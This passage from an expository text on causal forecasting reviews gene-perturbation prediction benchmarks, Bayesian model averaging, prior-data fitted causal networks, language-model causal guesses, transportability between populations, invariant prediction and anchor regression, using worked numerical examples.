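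In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells, and the other two, GEARS and CPA, were designed to predict the effects of altering genes. The first test used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them forecast the effects for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

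The models were compared with two simple forecasts, one predicting no change and the other using the additive rule. The rule adds changes in the logarithm of activity, so if one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the forecast for both together is a sixfold increase. The main error measure was the distance between the predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes (the square root of the summed squared differences). Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which had used none of the pairs. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes and when accuracy was measured by the correlation between predicted and observed changes.

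An additive rule can't predict interactions, so the deep models might have been useful there. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified them better than the forecast of no change did. The models mostly predicted that two effects would partly cancel out. They rarely predicted that the effects would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did.

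The second test was to forecast the effects of turning down genes that were never turned down in the training data, and it used three datasets from two types of cell. The simple forecasts were the average result of all the training experiments and the prediction of a small linear model. The linear model gives each measured gene and each targeted gene a short list of numbers, and learns how to combine the two lists to predict a change. No deep model consistently beat either simple forecast.

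The only method that consistently beat all the others was a linear model that had learned its description of each targeted gene from a separate set of similar experiments. For two of the three datasets, those experiments were on the other type of cell. Descriptions learned from millions of undisturbed cells were only slightly better than random ones, so data from past experiments were more useful for this purpose than a much larger amount of data from undisturbed cells. The test covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but the researchers invited the models' developers to check their code. Other groups reached similar conclusions, including Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

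### Whether the measures were at fault

The average of past experiments forecasts well partly because many experiments cause the same general reaction in a cell. Suppose, as an invented example, that turning down a gene changes 500 other genes by 1 unit each, as most experiments do, and also changes five particular genes by 3 units each. A forecast of no change has a total squared error of 545. The average forecast gets the 500 right and misses the five, for an error of 45. A model that gets the five exactly right but is off by 0.4 on each of the 500 has an error of 80, which is worse than the average, but it is the only one of the three that a biologist could use to learn what is special about that gene.

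*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* made this kind of argument. The preprint covers 14 datasets and tests how well each of 13 measures separates forecasts that should score well from those that should score badly. Squared error and the correlation of changes relative to untreated cells often did poorly. On measures that passed, such as those that weight certain genes more heavily or compare rankings, the deep models beat the average forecast, the forecast of no change and the linear model, and in some cases the additive rule.

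*AmbiModBench* (2026) calibrates measures in a similar way. It starts from the average response to 490 targeted genes and gradually mixes in results from a repeat of the experiment on the gene in question. A useful measure should rise steadily as the forecast goes from containing no information specific to that gene to being about as good as a second experiment. The benchmark also shuffles the genes in a forecast to check whether the measure's score changes.

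*The Delta Gap* (2026) used a better measure, scoring models on predicted changes, and found that a simple linear model still beat every deep variant tested. The best deep variant's predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the true changes across all genes and 0.27 across the 20 most affected. It got the direction of change right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another method averaged the known results of the past experiments that seemed most similar to the new one, and also reached 0.21. Choosing those experiments by looking at the true answer would have raised this to 0.59. The old experiments therefore contain much of the information the forecast needs, and the hard part is knowing which of them resemble the new one.

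Two other 2026 papers also favour simple methods. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) found that linear models that take seconds to minutes to fit beat deep ones at predicting results in cell types left out of the training data. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, studied yes-or-no questions, such as whether a gene's activity changes. Predicting each gene's most common past answer was correct 62% to 80% of the time on curated test sets but did very badly on the complete data, because the selection of test cases had made the task look easier than it was. On the complete data, copying answers from the most similar past cases did as well as methods based on large language models.

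The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is unsettled and recommends choosing a measure to suit the intended use. A biologist looking for a drug target needs to find the five unusual genes in the example above, so the average forecast would be useless despite its low error.

### Beyond the range of past values

An action can also be new because it takes a familiar setting further than anyone has before, like the half-price sale in a shop that has only tried small price cuts. Suppose the shop's deepest cut so far, 10%, raised sales by 20%. Three plausible curves of sales against price fit that result.

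| Assumed response | 5% cut | 10% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra point off adds the same amount | +10% | +20% | +100% |
| Each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.7% | +9% | +20% | +232% |
| The gain levels off at +60% | +11% | +20% | +52% |

The curves differ by less than 2 points at a 5% price cut, so it would be hard to tell them apart using ordinary sales records. At half price they differ by 180 points. More data on small cuts would improve the half-price forecast only slowly, and the forecast would still depend on the true curve keeping its shape at deeper cuts.

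None of the approaches in this section avoids the problem. A logit model fitted to short walks can forecast long ones only by assuming that each extra minute matters as much as the last. Todd and Wolpin's matching method gives no forecast for wages outside the observed range, which at least makes the gap visible. The factor method treats each setting as a separate category and assumes nothing about how similar settings compare, so it has no information about an untried 50% discount.

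A weaker assumption gives a less precise but safer forecast. If the shop owner assumes only that a deeper price cut never reduces sales, the owner can forecast that a half-price sale will raise sales by at least 20%, but can't set an upper limit from the records.

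## Filling the gaps with prior knowledge and small experiments

The shop owner's records put no upper limit on the effect of a half-price sale, but the owner surely doubts that sales would rise a hundredfold. A prior turns doubts like that into numbers by giving each possible causal model a probability before the data at hand come in. The forecast is then an average over the models:

P(y | do(x), data) = sum over models m of P(y | do(x), m) × P(m | data)

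The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to weight the models. Each model's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that model, rescaled so the weights add up to 1.

### Two models and one experiment

Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to two models. In model A, Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both. If someone sets X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 1 under A and 0.5 under B, so the forecast is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Ten million passive records would leave this forecast unchanged, because both models fit them equally well. A forecaster who began 90% sure of A would say 0.95, one who began 90% sure of B would say 0.55, and passive data would never bring them closer together.

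The survey *Causal Foundation Models* by Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) separates uncertainty about which model is right from ordinary randomness in the outcome. When several models fit the same records, only an intervention can reduce the first kind. A forecast of 0.75 doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is of each kind. For example, a coin known to land heads 75% of the time would get the same forecast, but tossing it once wouldn't improve the forecast for the next toss.

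Here we can learn something by setting X to 1 once. If Y comes out 0, A is wrong and the forecast for the next trial drops to 0.5. If Y comes out 1, which has a 75% chance, the probability of A rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

| Trials so far, all with Y = 1 | Probability of A | Forecast for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

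The value of a trial depends on the decision it informs. Suppose X is an additive in a workshop's glue and Y is whether a batch sets. A batch that sets is worth $100, half of batches set now, and using the additive every time would cost $30 more per batch. Before that cost, the additive gains $50 a batch if A is right and nothing if B is right. The average gain is $25, which is less than the $30 cost, so without a trial the workshop should keep its present routine.

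If the workshop tries one batch and the glue sets, the expected gain rises to $33 a batch, about $3 more than the additive costs. If the glue fails, the workshop drops the idea. Averaged over the two results, the trial is worth $2.50 for every later batch, or $250 over a hundred batches, while the trial batch loses $5 on average. Two trials are worth $6.25 a batch, and knowing the right model for certain would be worth $10. If the additive cost $60 a batch, no result could justify using it, so a trial would be worth nothing.

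Most experiments are less decisive than this, because few real models make an outcome certain. If A predicted success 60% of the time and B 50%, one success would raise the probability of A only from 50% to 55%. If A were true, it would take about 150 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor. A small experiment is therefore most useful when the candidate models make very different predictions.

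### Causes from a handful of cases

People often work out what causes what from two or three observations. *Theory-based causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that they start with a rough theory of the domain, covering what kinds of things it contains, which kinds can affect which, and what form the effects take. The theory narrows the possible causal graphs to a few and gives each a prior probability, which people then update on the observations using Bayes' rule.

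Psychologists study this with a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Assume the box lights up whenever at least one blicket is on it and never otherwise. If two blocks together light it up, and then the first block does so alone, the chance that the second block is a blicket depends on how common blickets are.

| | One block in six is a blicket | Five in six are |
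|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 17% | 83% |
| After both blocks together set off the box | 55% | 86% |
| After the first block also does so alone | 17% | 83% |

The first block's success explains the earlier result, so the probability that the second block is a blicket returns to its initial value. David Sobel, Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik (2004) found that four-year-olds reason roughly this way. The children were more willing to call the second block a blicket if they had already seen that blickets were common.

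Without the theory, the child would learn almost nothing from two trials. The child already assumes that blocks affect the box, that the light doesn't affect the blocks, and that the box is reliable. If the experimenter were secretly working a switch, the child would confidently draw the wrong conclusion from the same two trials.

### Training a network on simulated causal models

Averaging is easy with two models. With ten variables there are more possible graphs than anyone could list, and each graph allows endless mechanisms. Some researchers avoid the sum by training a neural network to produce its result directly. This kind of network is called a prior-data fitted network. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one as follows:

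1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
2. Use it to generate a table of passive data.
3. Replace the treatment's mechanism with a fixed value, 0 or 1, and generate outcomes for new cases.
4. Give the network the passive table, the details of a new case and the chosen treatment. The network returns a probability for each possible outcome, and the training program adjusts it to make the actual outcome more probable.
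5. Repeat this for millions of causal models, then freeze the network.

A user then enters a table of real data and a proposed action, and gets a forecast in one pass with no further training. Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and took 48 hours to train on one consumer graphics card.

This amounts to averaging, as models A and B illustrate. Suppose half the simulated systems follow A and half follow B. The passive tables look the same under both, and when the simulation sets X to 1, Y equals 1 three times in four across the mix. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and a forecast of 0.75 minimizes its average. Robertson and colleagues proved that this holds in general, so the simulator serves as the prior. A system it never produces gets no weight in the forecast, however well that system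 would fit the user's table.

The Do-PFN paper tests the method on six kinds of graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each, and compares it with a second network trained on the same systems to predict passive outcomes. Do-PFN was significantly more accurate about interventions, so the gain came from the simulated interventions and not only from training on similar data. It also roughly matched methods that were given the true graph.

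In a further test on tables of 5 to 2,000 rows, the network again performed about as well as a method that had the true graph, and its estimates improved as rows were added. When there was a hidden confounder, its forecasts were appropriately wide, and the actual outcome fell within the forecast ranges about as often as stated. These results are encouraging, but the test systems came from the same kind of simulator as the training ones, which is the easiest test for such a network.

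### Which systems to simulate

The networks differ mainly in the causal models their developers chose to simulate.

| Network | Simulated systems | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many graphs, some with hidden confounders | Nothing about the graph |
| CausalPFN | Only systems where adjusting for the recorded variables is enough | That no confounder is missing |
| CausalFM | Three separate networks: for adjustment, for the two-step method used with smoking and tar, and for instruments | Which of the three cases applies |
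| Partial-graph network | Many graphs, none with hidden variables | As much or as little of the graph as the user likes |

(An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing who gets the treatment, such as a randomised offer of a place on a course.)

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), who introduce CausalFM in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object to Do-PFN's approach because the forecast may never converge to the true effect, even with unlimited data, if the simulated systems include pairs like A and B. They want the user to decide first whether the effect is identified and leave only the estimation to the network. Their description of Do-PFN is fair, but I would call this lack of convergence a drawback only for a user who knows that nothing is hidden. For anyone else the uncertain forecast is the right one, and CausalPFN would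 give a precise answer that rests on an assumption that can't be checked from the data.

The partial-graph network in *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) lets the user mark each pair of variables as "causes", "doesn't cause" or "unknown". Causes may be indirect, so a user can enter that smoking causes cancer without knowing the biology in between. Many entries follow from the dates of the measurements, because a later measurement can't cause an earlier one.

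In their simplest example, Y rises by 0.25 for every unit that someone adds to T, but data collected without intervening fit a model in which Y causes T equally well. Until the user specifies the direction, the network's forecast is an even mixture of that effect and no effect. After that, the forecast matches the true effect.

On semi-synthetic data, which combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, entering the correct partial graph reduced the error in the estimated average effect on three of four datasets, in the best case from 46% of the true effect to 17%. The error rose slightly on the fourth, which had far more untreated than treated people. Accuracy fell quickly as Reuter and colleagues reversed more of the arrows, but only gradually as they replaced arrows with "unknown", so leaving out an uncertain arrow is safer than guessing.

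A network can also take the results of past experiments as input. *MapPFN* (2026), which was trained on simulated data, does this for experiments on cells. It takes a set of earlier interventions along with the passive data and doesn't need a causal graph. Giving it those interventions is like adding trials to the table for models A and B.

### How accurate the networks are

Stith and colleagues compared three of the networks with standard methods on data from an American job-training programme, again with simulated outcomes. The simulation used only recorded characteristics, so there was no hidden confounding. The errors below are percentages of the true average effect.

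| Method | Error, 16,177 people | Error, 2,675 people | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| 1/P weighting | 15% | 8% | Not given |

Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated only about a tenth of the effect. Hidden confounders in Do-PFN's training could explain its result, since they make "no effect" a real possibility, but they can't explain CausalFM's, because its network for this case was trained without them. The survey calls the pattern a systematic shrinkage towards zero and cites other researchers who traced a bias in some of these networks to simulated systems with too little confounding. Reuter and colleagues noticed something similar in their own simulator, where setting a variable and merely observing it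 usually led to similar forecasts.

One of the survey's authors also helped build CausalPFN, but an unconnected group got a similar ranking. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, found CausalPFN far ahead of the other two on the same job-training data.

In their main test, the researchers simulated 40 systems and gave each method four versions of the records, which differed only in the extra variable they included: the confounder, a step between treatment and outcome, an instrument, or noisy measurements of the confounder. CausalFM did best with the instrument. In the other three cases, TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes only passive forecasts, did best when combined with a formula for the effect that the researchers had chosen to suit the records.

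They also changed the systems to test whether the estimates would change correctly. When they reversed the confounder's influence but kept the treatment effect the same, CausalPFN's estimates still changed. When they doubled the effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not increase enough. TabPFN with an explicit formula generally handled both changes better.

Another of their tests used three real randomised trials, with an outcome measured before treatment began, so the true effect was zero. CausalFM had the lowest error on one trial and the second lowest on the other two. I give this result little weight because CausalFM tends to shrink its effect estimates towards zero.

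Training the model on the difference between each simulated person's treated and untreated outcomes removes some of the shrinkage. A simulation can produce both outcomes for the same person, whereas in reality we observe only one. Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 5 points, and unrecorded differences between people have a standard deviation of 10. The difference between a treated person and an untreated one then has a standard deviation of about 14, which makes the effect hard to detect, while the difference between one person's two outcomes is exactly 5.

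Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, retrained the networks on such pairs. Across five semi-synthetic datasets, Do-PFN's error in estimating the average effect fell from 89% to 31%, and the error of the partial-graph network, run without a graph, fell from 76% to 48%. CausalPFN didn't improve significantly. It was already trained to predict average outcomes, which contain much less of the noise. Danisman and colleagues still conclude that these networks don't solve causal inference, because passive data can't single out one causal model.

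### When the table is small

The job-training tables have thousands of rows, so they provide little evidence about scarce data. In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN and a similar network, Mitra, on as few as 200 rows. They put the networks inside a standard method that combines a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcome. They ran 200 simulations at each of three sample sizes, with all confounders recorded.

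In the harder version, where the analyst has only distorted measurements of the confounders, the networks' average error was below 10% of the true effect, compared with 15% for the best conventional method. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the truth about 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the conventional method. But the advantage grew with the amount of data. At 5,000 rows, TabPFN was off by less than 2%, compared with 8% to 10% for combinations of conventional methods. At 200 rows, every flexible method was much less accurate.

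On the small tables, TabPFN also tended to memorise who had been treated if it predicted each person's treatment from a table that included that person. In the easy version with 200 rows, its 95% intervals then contained the truth only 66% of the time, compared with 87% to 88% for conventional combinations that included simple regressions. The usual remedy is to split the sample and make each person's predictions from other people's data. Users of a pretrained model therefore still need to take the ordinary precautions, and with 200 rows and simple relationships a plain regression is hard to beat.

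### A version for time series

Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, built a simulator for systems that change over time, with 3 to 10 variables and effects delayed by up to three time steps. In 15% of the simulated systems, the causal graph occasionally changes. They trained a small network on 100,000 of these systems, which took 11 minutes on an ordinary processor, and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

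| | Correct direction of effect | Correlation with true size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network, systems like those in training | 70.4% | 0.821 |
| Network, systems outside the training range | 62.7% | 0.599 |
| Linear regression fitted to each series | 93.7% | 0.821 |
| Always predicting the mean | 60.4% | 0.286 |

The systems outside the training range had 8 to 10 variables, denser graphs and only the more complicated mechanisms. The last two rows of the table are for systems like those in training. Even on these familiar systems, the network got the direction wrong far more often than the regression did. On unfamiliar systems, it was barely better than the mean forecast had been on familiar ones. Comparisons of error size are harder to trust, because the paper reports two different errors for the same network. Thumm and Chen present the network as a proof of concept, and the simulator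 is the more useful contribution for now. For a single series long enough to fit a regression, the regression is the better choice.

### Guesses from language models

Language models can guess at causal relationships without any data on the variables, because people have written so much about causes and effects. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables and asked which one influences the other. The best accuracy was 97% on a standard set of pairs, 13 points above the best method that worked from the data. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, since the models could also reproduce parts of the benchmark. But for a forecaster who wants to know whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse, a remembered answer is about as useful as a reasoned one.

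Predicting the size of an effect is harder. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so couldn't have been in its training data. Most of these experiments tested how a short text changed people's stated opinions, which is close to an ideal task for a language model.

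The evidence is weaker in biology, where language models did no better than copying old answers in the gene study by Sun, Zhu and Chen.

Using a language model to simulate people also brings back confounding. Gui and Toubia (2023) pointed out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that changing one detail of a prompt changes what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out. Suppose the prompt asks whether a shopper would buy a soft drink, first at $1 and then at $4. A $4 drink suggests an airport, or a year when other drinks are expensive too. The model then simulates a different shopper in different circumstances at $4, so its answers estimate P(buy | price), the passive forecast.

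Gui and Toubia compared demand simulated by a language model with a real experiment on 40 products. They found that changing the price in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about details the prompt leaves out, which can produce implausible demand curves. Stating those details in the prompt can hold them fixed, but the model then gives them too much weight. Telling the model about the design of the experiment, including that the prices vary at random, worked better.

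A language model's guess is safest when used as a prior that an experiment can overturn. Suppose the guess makes a forecaster 90% sure of model A when model B is true. Each trial that sets X to 1 has a 50% chance of revealing the mistake, so the chance that five trials all fail to reveal it is 1 in 32.

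## Carrying a forecast to a new population

An experiment shows what an action does to the people who took part in it. Forecasters often need to know what it would do to other people, in a place where nobody has run the experiment. In an invented example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles finds that an exercise programme adds 2 points to a fitness score for young people and 10 points for old people. Half of the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average gain there is 6 points. New York hasn't tried the programme, but 80% of its people are old. If each age group responds as it did in Los Angeles, the average gain in New York will be

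0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 points

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, wrote the general version, the transport formula, like this:

P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population, and z is the group, here the age group. The calculation is the shop owner's adjustment with the new population's weights. The effect within each group, which is expensive to measure, comes from the trial, so the only data needed from New York is a census.

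As with other reweighting, the forecast is unreliable if the trial included few old people and unavailable if it included none.

### Marking where two populations differ

Demographers have reweighted results in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when it is valid. They start from the causal graph that the two populations share and add a square with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. In the exercise example, the only square points to age. By leaving fitness unmarked, a forecaster assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, and needs outside knowledge to do so.

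Reweighting is valid if the measured groups block every path from the markers to the outcome, and the action doesn't affect which group a person is in. A marker on the action doesn't make reweighting invalid. New Yorkers may be keener on exercise than Angelenos, but the trial assigned people to the programme at random, so its results don't depend on who would have chosen to join.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that a forecaster can easily reweight by the wrong variable. Suppose neither city records age, but both record fluency in English, which doesn't affect fitness. In Los Angeles, 80% of old people and 20% of young people are fluent. Fluent people there gain 8.4 points on average and the others gain 3.6, because most of the fluent people are old. The table gives two possible versions of New York. In version 1, people of all ages are more likely to be fluent than in Los Angeles. In version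 2, fluency depends on age as it does in Los Angeles, but more people are old.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are old | 50% | 80% |
| Share who are fluent | 80% | 68% |
| Forecast without reweighting | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Forecast reweighted by fluency | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| True average gain | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Reweighting makes a correct forecast wrong in version 1 and corrects less than half of the error in version 2. The forecaster can't tell from the share of fluent people which version is true, because either a different age mix or a different link between age and fluency could have produced that share. A forecaster who knew that version 2 was true and how fluency depends on age could work back from 68% to the age mix and get 8.4.

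A variable that the action changes needs different weights. Suppose 5% of patients on a heart drug have a heart attack if the drug lowers their cholesterol, and 10% do if it doesn't. The drug lowered cholesterol in 80% of the trial's patients, so 6% of them had heart attacks. If it lowers cholesterol in only half the patients in a new population, the forecast there is 7.5%. The weights are P*(z | x), the shares of people taking the drug in the new population whose cholesterol does and doesn't fall, and we can estimate them from ordinary records there. This requires that no hidden factor influences both cholesterol and drug use, or both cholesterol and heart attacks.

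No reweighting works if New Yorkers might respond differently at every age for reasons that nobody has measured. The marker then points to fitness itself, so the trial in Los Angeles provides little information about New York. If nothing hidden influences both joining the programme and fitness, New York's own records of people who joined are enough without the trial. But if there is such a confounder, those records have the same problem as the records that fitted both model A and model B. Only an experiment in New York or a stronger assumption can then identify the programme's effect there. For example, if New Yorkers are fitter than Angelenos by the same amount with or without the programme, the gains measured in Los Angeles still apply to each age group.

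*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a causal effect can be carried to a new population. It works for any causal graph with markers showing where the populations differ. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* explains that the underlying test is exact for causal effects, so if it fails, no formula will work without further assumptions.

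### Finding relationships that hold everywhere

To use the transport formula, someone must know which mechanisms the populations share. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, tried to learn this from data. Their method needs an outcome, a list of possible predictors, and a label that sorts the records into environments, such as regions, hospitals, or the periods before and after some event. The user doesn't have to know which variables differ between environments, but must assume that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same in all of them.

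1. For every possible set of predictors, fit a regression for the outcome.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same average and the same spread in every environment, and reject the set if they don't.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every set that survives.

For example, suppose a grain buyer wants to estimate farms' wheat harvests before the official figures come out. Rainfall affects the harvest, and the harvest affects how many lorries a farm hires. In suitable units, measured from the average, the harvest equals rainfall plus noise with variance 1, and the number of lorries equals the harvest plus noise with variance 1. Rainfall has variance 1 in the north and 4 in the south. With plenty of data, the regressions look like this.

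| Predictors | Weights, north | Error variance, north | Weights, south | Error variance, south | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | Rejected |
| Lorries | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Survives |
| Rainfall and lorries | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Survives |

The method reports rainfall because it is the only variable in both surviving sets. The set that also includes lorries survives because nothing has changed the way farms hire them. Adding a region where lorries are half the size would eliminate that set.

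If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes survives at least 95% of the time. When it survives, every variable the method reports is a direct cause, because the method reports only variables found in every surviving set. However, the method often reports nothing. With only one environment, the empty set passes the test except for chance rejections, so no variable is in every surviving set.

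Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To check a claim that one gene influences another, they looked at the second gene's activity in the strain lacking the first, which they had left out of the analysis. The method produced eight pairs, and six were right, compared with about 9% for random guesses. None of the four other methods got more than two out of eight right. With settings that accepted models that fitted less well, though, the method's accuracy fell to 9 out of 21.

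They also applied it to 4,739 American pupils, split by how far they lived from a four-year college. The method kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors of getting a degree. Only two recorded attributes had a clear influence: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. The right answer isn't known, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

### The safest forecast and what it costs

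The buyer's forecast from both variables has half the error variance of the forecast from rainfall alone, but it can be much less accurate if something other than the harvest changes the number of lorries. Suppose a strike cuts the number of lorries to 4 below average in a year of average rainfall. The strike doesn't affect the harvest, but the combined forecast falls to 2 below average, and its expected squared error rises from 0.5 to 5. The expected squared error of the forecast from rainfall alone stays at 1.

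*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states the general result for linear causal models. If people can intervene on any variables except the outcome, as strongly as they like, the forecast with the smallest worst-case error gives each direct cause of the outcome its true causal weight and every other variable a weight of zero. If a forecast's weight on a variable is wrong by w, setting that variable to a large value v adds (w × v)² to the squared error. Because v has no limit, any wrong weight makes the worst-case error unlimited.

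Most changes are milder than a strike. Suppose farms instead hire s more lorries than usual for any given harvest. The combined forecast's squared error is then 0.5 + s²/4, so the rainfall forecast is better only if s is more than about 1.4. This is a fairly large change, because the noise in the number of lorries has a standard deviation of 1.

Anchor regression is a compromise for forecasters who expect changes of limited size. An anchor is a variable from outside the system, such as the region or hospital, that accounts for some of the variation in the training data. When the anchor is a set of environments, the method chooses the weights that minimise

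(variance of errors within environments) + γ × (average squared mean error per environment)

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A higher γ penalises forecasts that are too high on average in one environment and too low in another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in linear systems, this sum equals the worst-case error over shifts that go in the directions in which the anchor already moved the system and are up to √γ times as large.

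In their example, the environment moves X up or down by 1, and a hidden variable H influences both X and Y. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but X is also correlated with H, so ordinary regression gives X a weight of 1.67. The table gives the expected squared errors when something shifts X by a fixed amount.

| Forecast | Weight on X | Shift of 1, as in training | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
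| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| True causal effect | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal forecast beats anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. It is also safe only against shifts in X. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable H instead, the causal forecast did worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift, because it does not use the information X carries about H.

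### Sixteen tests on real populations

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had some groups of people or institutions for training and others for testing. Nastl and Hardt used research on each task to sort the variables by their likely relationship to the outcome.

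A variable counted as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the variable. A wider set, called arguably causal, added variables whose influence is plausible or runs both ways. For predicting diabetes, the causal variables included education and past smoking. Obesity and diet were arguably causal, since a diagnosis can change both. High blood pressure counted as an effect, because diabetes raises the risk of it. The causal set contained 4 of the 25 available variables for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

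In all 16 tasks, the models with every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both on people like those in the training data and on new populations. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strictly causal set in every task. In seven tasks, the strictly causal models did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

The causal models weren't more stable either. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly more in the new group than the accuracy of models that used every variable. It fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because there the causal models always gave the same answer. Five tasks had variables that were clearly effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding these to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new groups.

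Five machine learning methods designed to find stable causal relationships did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run the methods. Invariant prediction found a cause in only one of the six tasks they tried it on.

Sorting variables into causes and effects required judgement, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the tests with single variables moved in or out, and with 500 random sets of variables per task. The only exceptions to the main finding came from the task of predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill the question tested improved the forecasts for new schools, although that skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

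The results on these tasks don't contradict the theory. Its guarantee covers arbitrarily strong changes to the predictors, while the differences between these groups seem to have been moderate. The guarantee also requires the model to include every direct cause, and a model with 5 variables out of thousands almost certainly doesn't.

Forecasting from causal variables alone also requires the mechanism that produces the outcome to be the same in every population, which the forecaster has to check and often can't. Nastl and Hardt cite smaller school classes, which raised achievement in Tennessee but much less in California. They also suggest a reason for using every variable. If a new group contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best forecast for each kind stays the same, so a model that is nearly the best possible in one group will be nearly the best in the other.

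These were tests of passive forecasts, so they don't count against the transport formula, which forecasts the effect of an action.

Later work gives some support to each side. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes many forecast failures in new populations to changes in hidden confounders. When a confounder changes, variables that carry information about it improve the forecast, whether or not they are causes. This fits both Nastl and Hardt's results and the example in which Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable.

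The best evidence for causal methods comes from intensive care, where many other methods for handling new hospitals had hardly improved on simple models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) covers 400,000 patients in nine databases. Anchor regression and a version of it that uses decision trees improved the forecasts notably, with the largest gains for the hospital data that differed most from the training data, which is where causal methods should help in theory.

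The same study measured how much local data a hospital needs before outside data stop being useful. With very few local records, a model trained only on the other databases works best. With more, it is better to refit that model to the local patients. With plenty, a model trained only on local patients is best.

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a causal graph and then favours likely causes when it builds new variables for a model, without excluding the others. The system beat its strongest competitor on 14 of 15 datasets. When conditions changed, its accuracy fell by up to four times less than that of a similar system without the causal guidance. The competitors were other programs for building variables, so the study didn't repeat Nastl and Hardt's comparison. Its result is still consistent with theirs, because the system keeps the non-causal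 variables.

Nastl and Hardt name a few tasks where causal methods might do better. One is predicting pneumonia deaths among patients treated at home, as in the earlier asthma example. Sending patients home is a much larger shift than a change from one group of patients to a similar one.

### What it takes to adapt to every change

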